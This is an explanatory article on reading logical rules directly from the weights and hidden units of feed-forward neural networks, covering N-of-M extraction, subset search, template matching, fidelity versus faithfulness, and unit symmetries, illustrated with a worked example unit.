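# Reading learned rules directly from a neural network's hidden units

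## What does it mean to read a rule directly from a network?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into logical rules that people can read and check. Most methods fit a second, simpler model to the network's behaviour and take the rules from that model. A smaller group reads the rules directly, by translating the network's own units and weights into logic. This works only under conditions that many networks do not meet.

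### Units, weights and rules

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from input to output. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe the usual layout: an input layer receives the features of a case, one or more hidden layers transform them, and an output layer gives the prediction. Each hidden unit (also called a neuron) does one small calculation. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

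z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies an activation function to z and passes the result, called its activity, to the next layer. A step function gives 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, gives 0 for negative z and z itself for positive z, so its output has no upper limit.

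Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, but it sets no such target for the hidden units. Huynh points out in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* that backpropagation, the standard training procedure, can produce any internal encoding as long as the final error is small.

An if-then rule has the form "if x₁ and not x₂ and x₅, then class 1". The conditions before "then" are its antecedents, and the conclusion is its consequent. An N-of-M rule is a compact variety that holds when at least N of its M listed conditions are true. It is equivalent to joining the conditions with "and" when N equals M, and with "or" when N equals 1.

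Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a single unit, Z, to show how to get a rule from weights. In a slightly adapted version of their example, Z has seven inputs, A to G, each either true (1) or false (0). The weights on A, C and F are 6.1, and those on B, D, E and G are 1.1. The bias is −10.9, so with a step activation Z outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 10.9. Finding a rule in a raw network requires a search, but a small table is enough to check one for Z, because its output depends only on how many of A, C and F are true.

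| True among A, C, F | Lowest sum (B, D, E, G all false) | Highest sum (B, D, E, G all true) | Number of inputs | Output of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 48 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 48 | 1 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 16 | 1 |

Two heavy inputs alone reach 12.2, which is enough to meet the threshold, while one heavy input plus all four light ones reaches only 10.5. The rule "if at least 2 of A, C, F, then Z" therefore gives Z's output on all 128 possible inputs, even though it omits four inputs whose weights are well above zero. This follows from the weights and the threshold, without any data.

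The rule stays the same for any threshold from 10.5 up to just under 12.2. At a threshold of 10, however, Z would also fire on the three inputs that combine one heavy condition with all four light ones, and the short rule would be wrong on those three.

How well the rule describes Z also depends on the activation function. With an ordinary logistic function, the strongest input that should leave Z off gives an activity of 0.40, and the weakest input that should turn it on gives 0.79. Neither is close to 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a unit in the next layer would receive these intermediate values. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, address this by making the logistic curve at least five times steeper at one stage of their method. For Z, a factor of five would change the two activities to about 0.12 and 0.998. With a ReLU, Z would output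 1.3 for A and C alone and 11.8 for all seven inputs together, so the rule would show whether Z is active but not how strongly.

Towell and Shavlik obtained rules of this form from networks they trained to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Under one of these rules, a site where the gene-copying protein binds counts as present when at least two of three listed bases are in place and none of three disallowed alternatives appears.

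### The families of extraction

Researchers classify extraction methods by how much of the network's internal workings they use, a scheme that goes back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The best-known example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It makes up inputs, gets the network's answer to each, and grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. Because TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, it would work equally well on an opaque model that isn't a neural network. A pedagogical learner that tried all 128 inputs of Z could also find the rule "at least 2 of A, C, F", but it couldn't determine that the sum exceeds the threshold by 1.3 in the closest firing case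 and falls short by 0.4 in the closest silent one.

Decompositional extraction works through a network one unit or layer at a time. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it, each hidden or output unit supplies the consequent of a rule, the units that feed into it supply the antecedents, and a final step merges the pieces into rules from input to output. Mixed, or "eclectic", methods examine the inside of the network but state rules that link inputs to outputs directly. One of them, DEDEC, analyses the weights to rank the inputs that a rule should mention.

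Specialists disagree about how to classify particular methods. In their 2023 review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues list Towell and Shavlik's N-of-M method as decompositional, while Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, call it eclectic. They also disagree about validity interval analysis, the main technique in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, which tests a proposed rule by propagating ranges of values through the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues as pedagogical. A method's category is therefore a poor guide to what it does with the weights.

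### Decompositional methods that fit a surrogate

A decompositional method can be indirect. El Mekkaoui and colleagues regard the great majority of extraction techniques as proxy methods, which build a transparent surrogate for the opaque model. A surrogate can replace the whole network or a single unit. To replace a unit, the surrogate is trained to predict the unit's activity from its inputs, and the resulting rules describe the surrogate.

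A method called CRED extracts rules from a network with one hidden layer by building decision trees for its hidden and output units. The review *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that CRED's successor, DeepRED, adds trees and intermediate rules for every hidden layer of a deeper network.

ECLAIRE, an algorithm by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, follows the same principle but is faster. It uses the activities of the hidden layers throughout and doesn't inspect the weights. It first runs a set of samples through the network and records each hidden layer's activities and the class the network predicts. A standard tree-learning program then learns rules that predict the class from those activities. Such a rule might require one hidden unit to be above 0.7 and another below 0.2, which means little to a reader, so ECLAIRE fits more trees that use the input features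 to predict whether those conditions hold.

Huynh's method, which he calls decompositional, combines surrogate models with direct reading. It always fits a decision tree as a surrogate for the step from the hidden units to the output. For binary inputs, it fits another tree from the inputs to the hidden units. For continuous inputs, it prunes the unneeded weights and then reads the pruned unit directly, writing the remaining weights as an inequality. This works because the logistic function always increases, so the unit's activity lies between r₁ and r₂ exactly when the weighted sum lies between two corresponding values.

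### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is how often a set of rules or a network gives the correct answer. Craven and Shavlik measure it as the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

Fidelity is how often the rules give the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. Reproducing the network's mistakes therefore raises a rule set's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

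Faithfulness is the degree to which the rules describe the computation inside the network, not only its outputs. Rules can match every output in a test and still include conditions that the network does not use to compute those outputs.

The accuracy of extracted rules can be higher or lower than their fidelity to the network. In a promoter experiment by Craven and Shavlik, the network classified 90.6% of the test examples correctly and the TREPAN tree 87.6%, but the tree agreed with the network on only 85.7%. The tree must therefore have been correct on some examples where it disagreed with the network.

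Unit Z shows that a rule can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose that A and C have the same value in every case in a sample, and F is always false. A decision tree fitted to Z's activity on that sample needs only one test, "if A, then Z", and has 100% fidelity there. Yet A contributes only 6.1, and adding all four light inputs raises the sum to only 10.5, which is not enough to make Z fire. The one-test rule is wrong on 32 of the 128 possible inputs. A larger sample would probably have exposed the error in this small example, but no sample comes close to covering all the input combinations for a unit with hundreds of inputs.

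Rules read directly from a network can also be unfaithful to it. Towell and Shavlik warn that, unless they copy a unit and all its links, extracted rules may hold when the network's unit is off and fail when it is on. They attribute most of these errors to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules omit. In Z, the small weights can be safely omitted because their total, 4.4, is not enough to exceed the threshold when added to one heavy input. Each unit needs a separate check of this kind.

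### Why anyone wants a direct reading

The oldest motive is auditing. Towell and Shavlik argue that it is hard to be confident that a network is reliable if it cannot explain its decisions, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that models can show promising results for the wrong reasons. A surrogate helps an auditor only partly, because a tree can look sensible even if the network works differently. A correct direct reading shows how the units it covers work.

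The difference is clearer when someone wants to correct a rule. If an expert decides that Z should require all three of A, C and F, an engineer can raise its threshold from 10.9 to 17, because two heavy inputs with all the light ones reach 16.6 and three heavy ones alone reach 18.3. The effect of this change on Z is known in advance for every input. Editing a surrogate tree, by contrast, doesn't change the network. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between extracting rules, which lets people inspect a model, and injecting them, which gives its designers more control over it.

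Rules also let one system use what another has learned. Towell and Shavlik considered it nearly impossible to transfer what a network has learned directly to a different kind of learner, but such a learner can use a written rule. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes using rules from one domain to improve learning in a related one. A surrogate may serve this purpose just as well. Someone who wants a compact, accurate classifier and does not mind how the original network reached its answers has little reason to insist on a direct reading.

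The first extraction methods date from 1988, and the early ones mostly looked for sets of incoming weights large enough to switch a unit on. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik added N-of-M rules, which they read from networks originally built from expert rules. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) recast the task as learning a second model from the network's answers, which removed the need for special architectures. Interest then declined. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suspect that neural networks had gone out of fashion, while d'Avila Garcez and colleagues point to searches through combinations of weights that did not scale to larger, newer networks. Deep learning revived the subject by making opacity a practical problem again. El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 distinct methods for feed-forward networks by the end of 2023, only three of them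 limited to explaining single decisions. Ciatto and colleagues, who include other kinds of model, analysed 132. Some of the newer work extracts rules only from chosen layers or modules instead of translating the whole network.

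## When does a hidden unit have a stable symbolic identity?

A hidden unit has a symbolic identity if the truth value of one stated condition can replace the unit's activity. The identity is stable if that condition stays the same when something else changes, such as the input or the amount of training. "Symbolic identity" has no agreed formal definition. Towell and Shavlik write about the "meaning" of a unit, while Thrun asks whether a unit represents a clear logical entity.

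Symbolic identity is hard to define, partly because every on-or-off unit has one in a weak sense. With binary inputs and a step activation, a unit outputs 1 for some input combinations and 0 for the rest, and a long enough formula can list the combinations that give 1. For Z, the list would have 64 entries. The rule "at least 2 of A, C, F" replaces the whole list, and rule extraction needs short, readable conditions like this one. There is no accepted limit on how long the condition may be.

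### What extraction methods assume

According to Towell and Shavlik, almost every extraction method assumes that training does not change a unit's meaning much, and that every unit's activation is always close to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive).

A method can keep a unit's label if it assumes that training leaves the unit's meaning roughly unchanged. In Towell and Shavlik's work, the labels come from KBANN, a program that turns expert rules into a network before training starts. KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules, puts large weights on the links that the rules call for and adds links with small weights elsewhere. The untrained network then gives exactly the same answers as the rules. In the promoter task, for example, one unit starts out as "minus-10", the name of a binding site. If its meaning stays roughly the same during training, the extracted rule can carry that name and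 a biologist will recognise it. Towell and Shavlik report that two earlier researchers, Saito and Nakano, had no expert rules to supply names. They wrote rules directly from inputs to outputs and got more than 400 for a single output unit.

The on-or-off assumption lets a method treat each unit as a Boolean (true-or-false) rule. An active unit adds the full weight of each outgoing link to the next unit's input, and an inactive unit adds nothing, so the weights and the bias determine whether the next unit fires. Activities also never fall below zero, so a link with a negative weight can only add a negated condition to a rule, which makes the search for rules much smaller.

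Networks that start from rules meet both assumptions more easily, because their units begin with a name and with weights that already approximate a threshold. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) describes such a network, trained to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts surplus stretches out of a gene's message. The expert rules classified only 61% of the examples correctly and lacked some of the necessary concepts, so the researchers added hidden units with small random weights, each covering a window of 20 bases. After training, the units built from rules were almost always near 0 or 1. The added units were less reliably so, and the researchers sometimes had to steepen these units' logistic curves step by step during training. The added units also had no labels, so the researchers named each one after the stretch of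 DNA it covered.

Towell and Shavlik accept that randomly configured networks violate the assumptions of their N-of-M method. In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1993) later applied the method to other networks using soft weight-sharing, a training method that draws the weights into clusters. Clustering makes the weights easier to read but does not label the hidden units.

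Starting from rules does not guarantee that a hidden unit will keep its meaning. When the expert rules lack a concept that the task requires, training alters existing units to fill the gap, and Towell and Shavlik report that this often causes large shifts in meaning. They still found meanings "usually" quite stable in the networks they examined, but they based this on inspection rather than a count.

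### Unit Z as an input to the next layer

The on-or-off assumption can fail even when the rule for a unit is correct. With an ordinary logistic activation, unit Z can output as little as 0.79 when its rule holds and as much as 0.40 when it does not.

Suppose a unit in the next layer should compute "Z₁ or Z₂", where Z₁ and Z₂ are units like Z with separate inputs. It has a weight of 6 on each and a threshold of 3. These numbers work if activities are exactly 0 or 1, since one active unit sends 6 and two inactive units send nothing. But if both units are at 0.40, the sum is 4.8, which exceeds the threshold even though both conditions are false. With logistic curves five times steeper, the sum falls to 1.4 and the "or" rule is correct again.

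Z's activity is within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on 110 of the 128 possible inputs and in between on the other 18. In those 18 cases, it depends on how many light inputs are true. With one heavy input true, the light inputs can raise Z's activity from 0.008 to 0.40. The rule for Z can omit the light inputs, but an exact account of the next layer may need to include them.

### Label, condition and effect

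A unit's "meaning" covers three things that can change separately. Its label is the name people give it. Its triggering condition is whatever turns it on, which depends on the incoming weights, the bias and any earlier layers. Its effect is the difference its activity makes later in the network, which depends on the outgoing weights.

In Towell and Shavlik's promoter networks, some hidden units kept their labels while their conditions or effects changed. The expert rules for the minus-10 site required every listed base to match, but after training, the units with that label accepted partial matches. Other units stood for "conformation", the twist in the DNA that lines up the two binding sites. The extracted rule for a promoter includes only the binding sites, so the conformation units no longer had a visible effect. Towell and Shavlik think this loss reflects the data and not their method,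 because a program that revises rules without a neural network also dropped the conformation rules.

Sutton (1986), in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, considers how training could use the difference between a unit's condition and its effect. If the condition stops being useful, training could shrink the unit's outgoing weight and leave its incoming weights alone. Raising that one weight later would bring the unit back. Backpropagation changes the incoming weights as well, so the network has to relearn the old condition from the beginning.

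### Four kinds of stability

A claim that a unit is stable is incomplete until it specifies what is varying. There are at least four possibilities.

A hidden unit's symbolic identity is stable across inputs when one condition accounts for the unit's activity on every possible input. The rule "if A, then Z" does not meet this standard because it fits one sample but fails on other inputs.

A hidden unit is stable across training steps if its condition at the end of training is the same as at an earlier point. Towell and Shavlik need this stability to keep their labels, and in their case the expert rules give the earlier condition.

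A hidden unit is stable across reruns if a second training run, with a new random start or slightly different data, produces a unit with the same condition. Towell and colleagues give some early evidence. They trained their splice-junction network ten times, with any two training sets sharing 89% of their examples. In one run, the rules for the added units contained 20 conditions, 14 of which appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. The researchers knew which units to compare because each added unit had a fixed window of DNA and a fixed output. Units in an ordinary hidden layer lack these markers, so they are harder to match across runs.

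Stability under later fine-tuning means that the condition survives further training on new examples. Sutton gives a reason to doubt that it will. In his example, three hidden units feed an output unit through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, changing the incoming weights of the unit behind the 10 affects performance ten times as much as the same change behind the 1, and 100 times as much as the same change behind the 0.1. Backpropagation makes the largest changes where the effect is largest, so training on new examples alters most the unit that already has the most influence on the output.

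Towell and Shavlik cite Sutton to suggest that hidden units' meanings may not be stable in general. Sutton argues from the form of the learning rule, not from measurements of trained units. His argument is also weaker for training procedures that set a separate step size for each weight, which he suggests as a remedy.

The four kinds are independent enough that evidence for one provides little information about the others. For example, a unit could follow its rule on every input today but a different rule after a week of fine-tuning.

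### Units that swap places or turn into their negations

Comparing reruns requires a way to tell which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. A unit's position in its layer is no help. The output of a network with one hidden layer of h units is

y = v₁s(z₁) + v₂s(z₂) + … + vₕs(zₕ) + c

where s is the activation function, z₁ is the weighted sum (with bias) of unit 1, v₁ is its outgoing weight, and c is the bias of the output. The order of the terms makes no difference to the total. If an engineer exchanges units 3 and 7, and moves all their weights and biases with them, the network gives the same output as before for every input. This works with any activation function, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the name "unit 7" identifies a unit only within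 one particular copy of a network.

The strength of a unit's activity can be arbitrary too. With a ReLU, doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles the activity, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. The condition for the unit to be active stays the same, because doubling the ReLU's input does not change its sign. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for the logistic function, which does not grow in proportion to its input.

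Logistic units have a different symmetry, which reverses the condition itself. It follows from the formula for s:

s(−z) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − s(z)

Multiplying by the outgoing weight v and rearranging gives

v·s(z) = v − v·s(−z)

The left side is what the unit contributes to the next layer. The right side is what it contributes after its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight v are all reversed in sign, plus a constant v that the receiving unit can add to its own bias. The two sides are equal for every z, so the network's output does not change. But the new unit is on when z is negative instead of positive, so its symbolic reading changes from "P" to "not P".

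Applying the change to Z gives weights of −6.1 on A, C and F, weights of −1.1 on the light inputs and a bias of +10.9. The new unit is on when fewer than two of A, C and F are true, which can be written as "if at least 2 of not-A, not-C, not-F". Suppose the receiving unit has a weight of 4 on Z and a bias of −2. When Z's activity is 0.79, the receiving unit's sum is 4 × 0.79 − 2 = 1.16. After the change, Z's activity is 0.21, the weight is −4 and the bias is +2, so the sum is still −4 × 0.21 + 2 = 1.16.

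The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, so the negated unit needs no added constant. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) uses tanh as its opening example of how different networks can compute the same function. A ReLU unit cannot be replaced by its negation in this way, because its activity is zero for every negative z, while the reversed unit's activity grows as z becomes more negative.

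Towell and colleagues encountered the negation problem in the units they added. These units started with weights near zero, and whether one ended up representing a feature or its absence was arbitrary. Rules read directly from the units were full of needless double negatives, so the researchers reversed every added unit that had a negative bias and adjusted the biases of the receiving units to compensate. This convention selects one of two equivalent readings of a unit, and comparing units across reruns requires a similar convention.

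For some networks, any two versions that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) gives this result for tanh networks with one hidden layer, a single output and no superfluous units. Five hidden units allow 120 orders and 32 choices of sign, so there are 3,840 versions of the network, all with the same five conditions or their negations. The same count holds for the logistic function because it is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

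The result is of limited use for reruns because it concerns networks that compute the same function over the whole range of inputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that networks that agree only on a finite sample can differ in more ways. Networks can also differ in their superfluous units. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the total of their outgoing weights matters, so training can divide that total between them in any proportion. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also describes constant units, whose incoming weights are all zero. Their activity never changes, so it can't represent a condition.

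A single unit can even be replaced by two without changing the network's output. The clipped ReLU gives 0 when z is below 0, z when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that one such unit equals the sum of two units with inputs 2z and 2z − 1, each weighted by ½. The first new unit rises as z goes from 0 to ½, and the second rises as z goes from ½ to 1. Both match the original unit when z is a whole number but can differ from it at other values, so the on-or-off assumption matters here too.

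### Distributed representations and polysemantic units

Thrun argued in 1994 that a hidden unit often has no readable condition at all, a question the symmetries leave open. In a distributed representation, a network encodes each concept in the joint activity of many units, so a single unit typically isn't a clear logical entity. Translating units one at a time then produces rules about things that have no meaning on their own. His example was a network with five hidden units that modelled the movements of a robot arm. Its internal values were continuous and distributed, and he considered it difficult to turn into rules unit by unit.

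Thrun anticipated the reply that people who want rules should build networks suited to rule extraction. He answered that this would exclude most existing networks, whose designers had barely considered extracting rules. He also thought it would discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credit for networks' ability to handle new cases.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks designed to be read as formulas in a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It claims that the formula is an exact reading when every unit meets a stated requirement. The paper says that older methods, including Towell and Shavlik's, leave an irreducible gap between rules and network. That criticism is too sweeping, since Z with a step activation matches its rule on all 128 inputs. The claim about exact readings partly answers Thrun's objection, because a designer can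 avoid unclear units by choosing the architecture in advance. It doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

Thrun's point about new cases is harder to settle. Towell and colleagues connected each added unit to only one output, so that two outputs could not use the same unit for different features. They cited work by Dietterich and colleagues suggesting that shared hidden units contribute little to how well a network classifies. The added units improved accuracy, but they supplemented expert rules on a single DNA task, so the result is weak evidence about networks in general.

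A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated conditions. For example, a network could sort pictures into cats, trucks, ships and birds using two on-or-off hidden units, one that is on for cats and trucks and another that is on for cats and ships. The next layer can identify all four classes without error, because both units on means a cat, only the first means a truck, only the second means a ship, and neither means a bird. But neither unit stands for one natural concept. Sharing units this way lets a network distinguish more classes with the same number of units. Ten on-or-off units can distinguish 1,024 classes in combination, but only ten if each class has its own unit.

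Such a unit still has a condition in the weak sense, here "cat or truck", and a direct reading could state it correctly. But if the list had hundreds of unrelated items, the reading would be of little use. The unit is also easy to mislabel, because someone who looked only at animal pictures would call it a cat detector. Sutton describes how training might produce such units. Ideally, a network would form new features from unused units, but backpropagation tends to make units already in use serve "double-duty" instead.

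Polysemantic units also make a network harder to correct. Raising the threshold of Z changes one rule predictably. But a higher threshold that stops the cat-and-truck unit from firing at vans could also stop it from firing at some cats, which the network would then classify as ships.

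## How are rules read from the weights of an ordinary unit?

If a hidden unit is reliably on or off, its condition can be found by calculating which combinations of inputs push the weighted sum above the threshold. Researchers developed three main ways to do this in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Subset search lists the combinations. The N-of-M algorithm groups similar weights before it writes a rule. Template matching looks for the simple rule whose ideal weights are closest to the unit's own. Unit Z is small enough that all three can be applied to it by hand. It has weights of 6.1 on A, C and F, weights of 1.1 on B, D, E and G, and a threshold of 10.9.

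### Subset search

Subset search looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on, whatever the other inputs are. In the simplest version that Towell and Shavlik describe, a program tries single inputs, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on until it has tried every set. Each set whose weights add up to more than the threshold becomes a rule. The program then deletes any rule that a shorter one already covers.

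No single input is enough for Z, because the largest weight is 6.1. Of the 21 pairs, only {A, C}, {A, F} and {C, F} exceed the threshold, with a sum of 12.2. Larger sets add nothing new, because every larger set that exceeds the threshold already contains one of these pairs. The search therefore returns three rules:

- if A and C, then Z
- if A and F, then Z
- if C and F, then Z

Together, the rules are equivalent to "at least 2 of A, C, F". This translation is exact for a step activation. The search leaves Z unchanged and uses no data.

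Negative weights lead to negated conditions and complicate the search. Towell and Shavlik's program first finds sets of positive inputs that exceed the threshold. For each set, it then looks for the smallest sets of negative inputs that can cancel the surplus. The resulting rule holds when every input in the positive set is true and each cancelling set has at least one false input.

Suppose Z had an eighth input, H, with a weight of −3. A and C exceed the threshold by 1.3, which H can cancel, so the rule becomes "if A and C and not H, then Z". Adding any two light inputs raises the surplus to 3.5, which H cannot cancel, so "if A and C and B and D, then Z" holds whether or not H is true. All three heavy inputs together also outweigh H. The link from H therefore makes the light inputs relevant again, and a complete search returns 22 rules instead of three: three that require "not H", 18 that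 combine a heavy pair with two light inputs, and one for A, C and F.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 128 for Z but more than a million for 20 inputs. The promoter network has 228 input units, four for each of 57 DNA bases, and a unit connected to all of them has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets.

Every practical version therefore limits the search. Saito and Nakano, who published an early version in 1988, allowed at most four conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik objected that some rules need more, and that even the lowest safe limit for one of their tasks could require examining over 100,000 sets. They instead limited the number of rules for each unit, which left about 300 rules per network. A limited search can still return correct rules, but the unit may also fire in cases that no rule covers.

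### The N-of-M algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists of rules from subset search often hid a simpler pattern. In one small example, four separate rules amounted to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Their six-step N-of-M algorithm looks for such patterns directly and assumes that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable.

| Step | What the program does | Result for Z | Effect on the unit |
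|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Group | Puts links with similar weights together | {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G} | None |
| 2. Average | Gives each link its group's mean weight | Weights of 6.1 and 1.1 | Changes the weights |
| 3. Drop | Removes groups that do not affect whether the unit fires | Only {A, C, F} remains | Removes links |
| 4. Refit | Retrains the biases on data, with the weights fixed | Not needed | Changes the bias |
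| 5. Write | States the remaining weights and threshold as a rule | Z if 6.1 × (number true among A, C, F) > 10.9 | None |
| 6. Simplify | Replaces weights with counts where possible | Z if at least 2 of A, C, F | None |

Steps 5 and 6 give an exact translation of the unit as modified by steps 2 to 4. Whether the rule also fits the original unit depends on how much those three steps changed it.

The program starts with each link in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. In the original version of the example, published by Towell and Shavlik in 1991, Z's heavy weights are 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and its light weights are between 1.0 and 1.2. Averaging the weights within each group does no harm. Even before averaging, the threshold of 10.9 separates any two heavy inputs, whose weights total at least 12.0, from one heavy input with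 all the light ones, whose weights total at most 10.6.

Averaging the weights can make the extracted rule wrong. Towell and colleagues give another example, a unit with a threshold of 10 and four lighter weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The three largest add up to 10.1, just enough to switch the unit on. The extracted rule gives each of the four a weight of 3.2, so any three add up to only 9.6. The rule is therefore wrong on one of the unit's 128 possible inputs.

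The program has two tests for dropping a group. The first uses arithmetic to check whether the group can ever carry the sum across the threshold. Z's light group cannot, so the program drops it. The second sets the group's input to zero, runs the training examples through the network, and drops the group if this never switches the unit on or off. If Z had a threshold of 10, the light group would matter for three of the 128 inputs. If the training set contained none of those three, the program would drop the group under the second test, and the rule would be wrong on all three.

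Towell and Shavlik found that the first three steps can raise a network's error rate significantly, so they retrain the biases by backpropagation to compensate. The final rules are therefore even less of a direct translation of the original network, because their thresholds come from a second round of training.

Simplification is exact but not always possible. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 10, four inputs of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. It fires if at least two of the 5.1 inputs are true, or one 5.1 input and two 3.5 inputs, or all three 3.5 inputs. The program writes these as three rules. If a unit would need more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum and threshold, so the reader gets an inequality instead of a logical rule.

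These approximations make the method much faster than subset search. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

### Template matching

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, start from the possible rules and ask which one the unit's weights most resemble. A template is the set of weights that an ideal unit for a given rule would have, apart from an overall scale p. For "at least n of m conditions", the template has a weight of p on each listed input (−p if the condition is negated), zero on every other input, and a bias of (1 + m − 2n)p.

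The method codes false as −1 and true as +1, so Z must be converted first. The conversion halves its weights to 3.05 and 0.55. The new bias b is half the sum of the old weights (11.35) minus the old threshold (10.9), or 0.45. The converted unit fires in the same cases as before.

The next step is to find the scale that brings each template as close as possible to the actual weights:

p* = [sum of |w| over the listed inputs + (1 + m − 2n)b] / [m + (1 + m − 2n)²]

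For "at least 2 of A, C, F", m is 3 and n is 2, so 1 + m − 2n is zero and p* is 9.15/3 = 3.05. The template matches the three heavy weights perfectly and misses the four light weights and the bias. Alexander and Mozer measure the mismatch as an extraction error, the squared distance between the template t and the actual weights w (both including the bias) as a share of the squared length of w:

extraction error = 100% × ‖t − w‖² / ‖w‖²

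For Z, the error is 1.41/29.32, or 4.8%. The next-best template, "at least 3 of A, C, F and two of the light inputs", has an error of 28%, so the method chooses the correct rule.

The comparison is quick because most templates can be ruled out in advance. Seven inputs allow 10,206 different n-of-m rules, but Alexander proved that for each choice of n and m, the method needs to consider only the inputs with the largest weights. The sign of the bias excludes about half of the remaining templates, which leaves 16 for Z. For k inputs, the number of templates left grows with k². It grows only linearly for plain "and" or "or" rules, and with k³ if the method also covers certain nested rules, such as "at least 5 of these 6, or this one". The shortcut relies on the −1 and +1 coding and does not work with 0 and 1.

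A low extraction error does not guarantee a correct rule, because the measure compares weights, not outputs. For example, suppose a unit has no bias, three weights of 3 and 100 weights of 0.1. The template "at least 2 of the three heavy inputs" has an error of only 3.6%, but the light inputs can contribute up to 10 in total, while the heavy inputs can contribute at most 9. The measure squares the weights, so the small ones add little to the error even when their combined effect decides whether the unit fires.

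Template matching replaces the unit's weights with the template's, so it is an approximation unless the two sets of weights agree. It needs no training data, although in one test Alexander and Mozer briefly retrained the output units after extracting the hidden units' rules. They expect Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate, but consider it slow, dependent on the training examples and not fully symbolic, since many of its rules remain inequalities.

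Their results illustrate the trade-off. On the promoter task, template matching produced a single rule, "at least 5 of 13 listed bases". It classified 87.6% of new examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network and the 93–96% that they quote for Towell and Shavlik. On two other tasks, the rules and the network differed by less than one percentage point. The rules scored 95.9% at predicting politicians' parties from their votes, against 95.7% for the network, and 95.2% at diagnosing breast cancer, against 95.8%.

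### From single units to a whole network

A rule for a unit in a later layer refers to units in the previous layer, so it means little to a reader until those units also have rules. The simplest way to connect the layers is substitution. If the output's rule requires Z and another unit, the program replaces each with its rule and continues until only input features remain.

Substitution can make rule sets grow quickly. Suppose a unit fires when at least two of three earlier units fire, and each of those has a rule like Z's over its own inputs. Written as plain "and" rules over the inputs, the unit's condition needs 27 rules with four conditions each. Another layer of the same kind raises this to 2,187 rules with eight conditions each. If each unit keeps its own rule and a name, thirteen N-of-M rules are enough for this larger case, but the names then have to mean something. *Layerwise symbolic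 knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) also points out that mistakes in one layer's rules pass upwards and compound, which can sharply reduce how well the complete rule set matches the network.

Lu, Setiono and Liu give a complete example in *NeuroRule* (2017, originally 1995). They trained a network to sort 1,000 invented people into two groups using nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. They knew the true rule for Group A, which combined salary bands with age bands. The network had four hidden units and 386 links, far too many to read.

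They therefore pruned the network. Their program removes a link from an input to a hidden unit if the product of its weight and the hidden unit's largest outgoing weight is close enough to zero. It then retrains the network and repeats the process as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level, here 90%. A penalty on weights during the original training helps by driving many of them towards zero. Only 17 links and three hidden units remained, and no hidden unit had more than five inputs.

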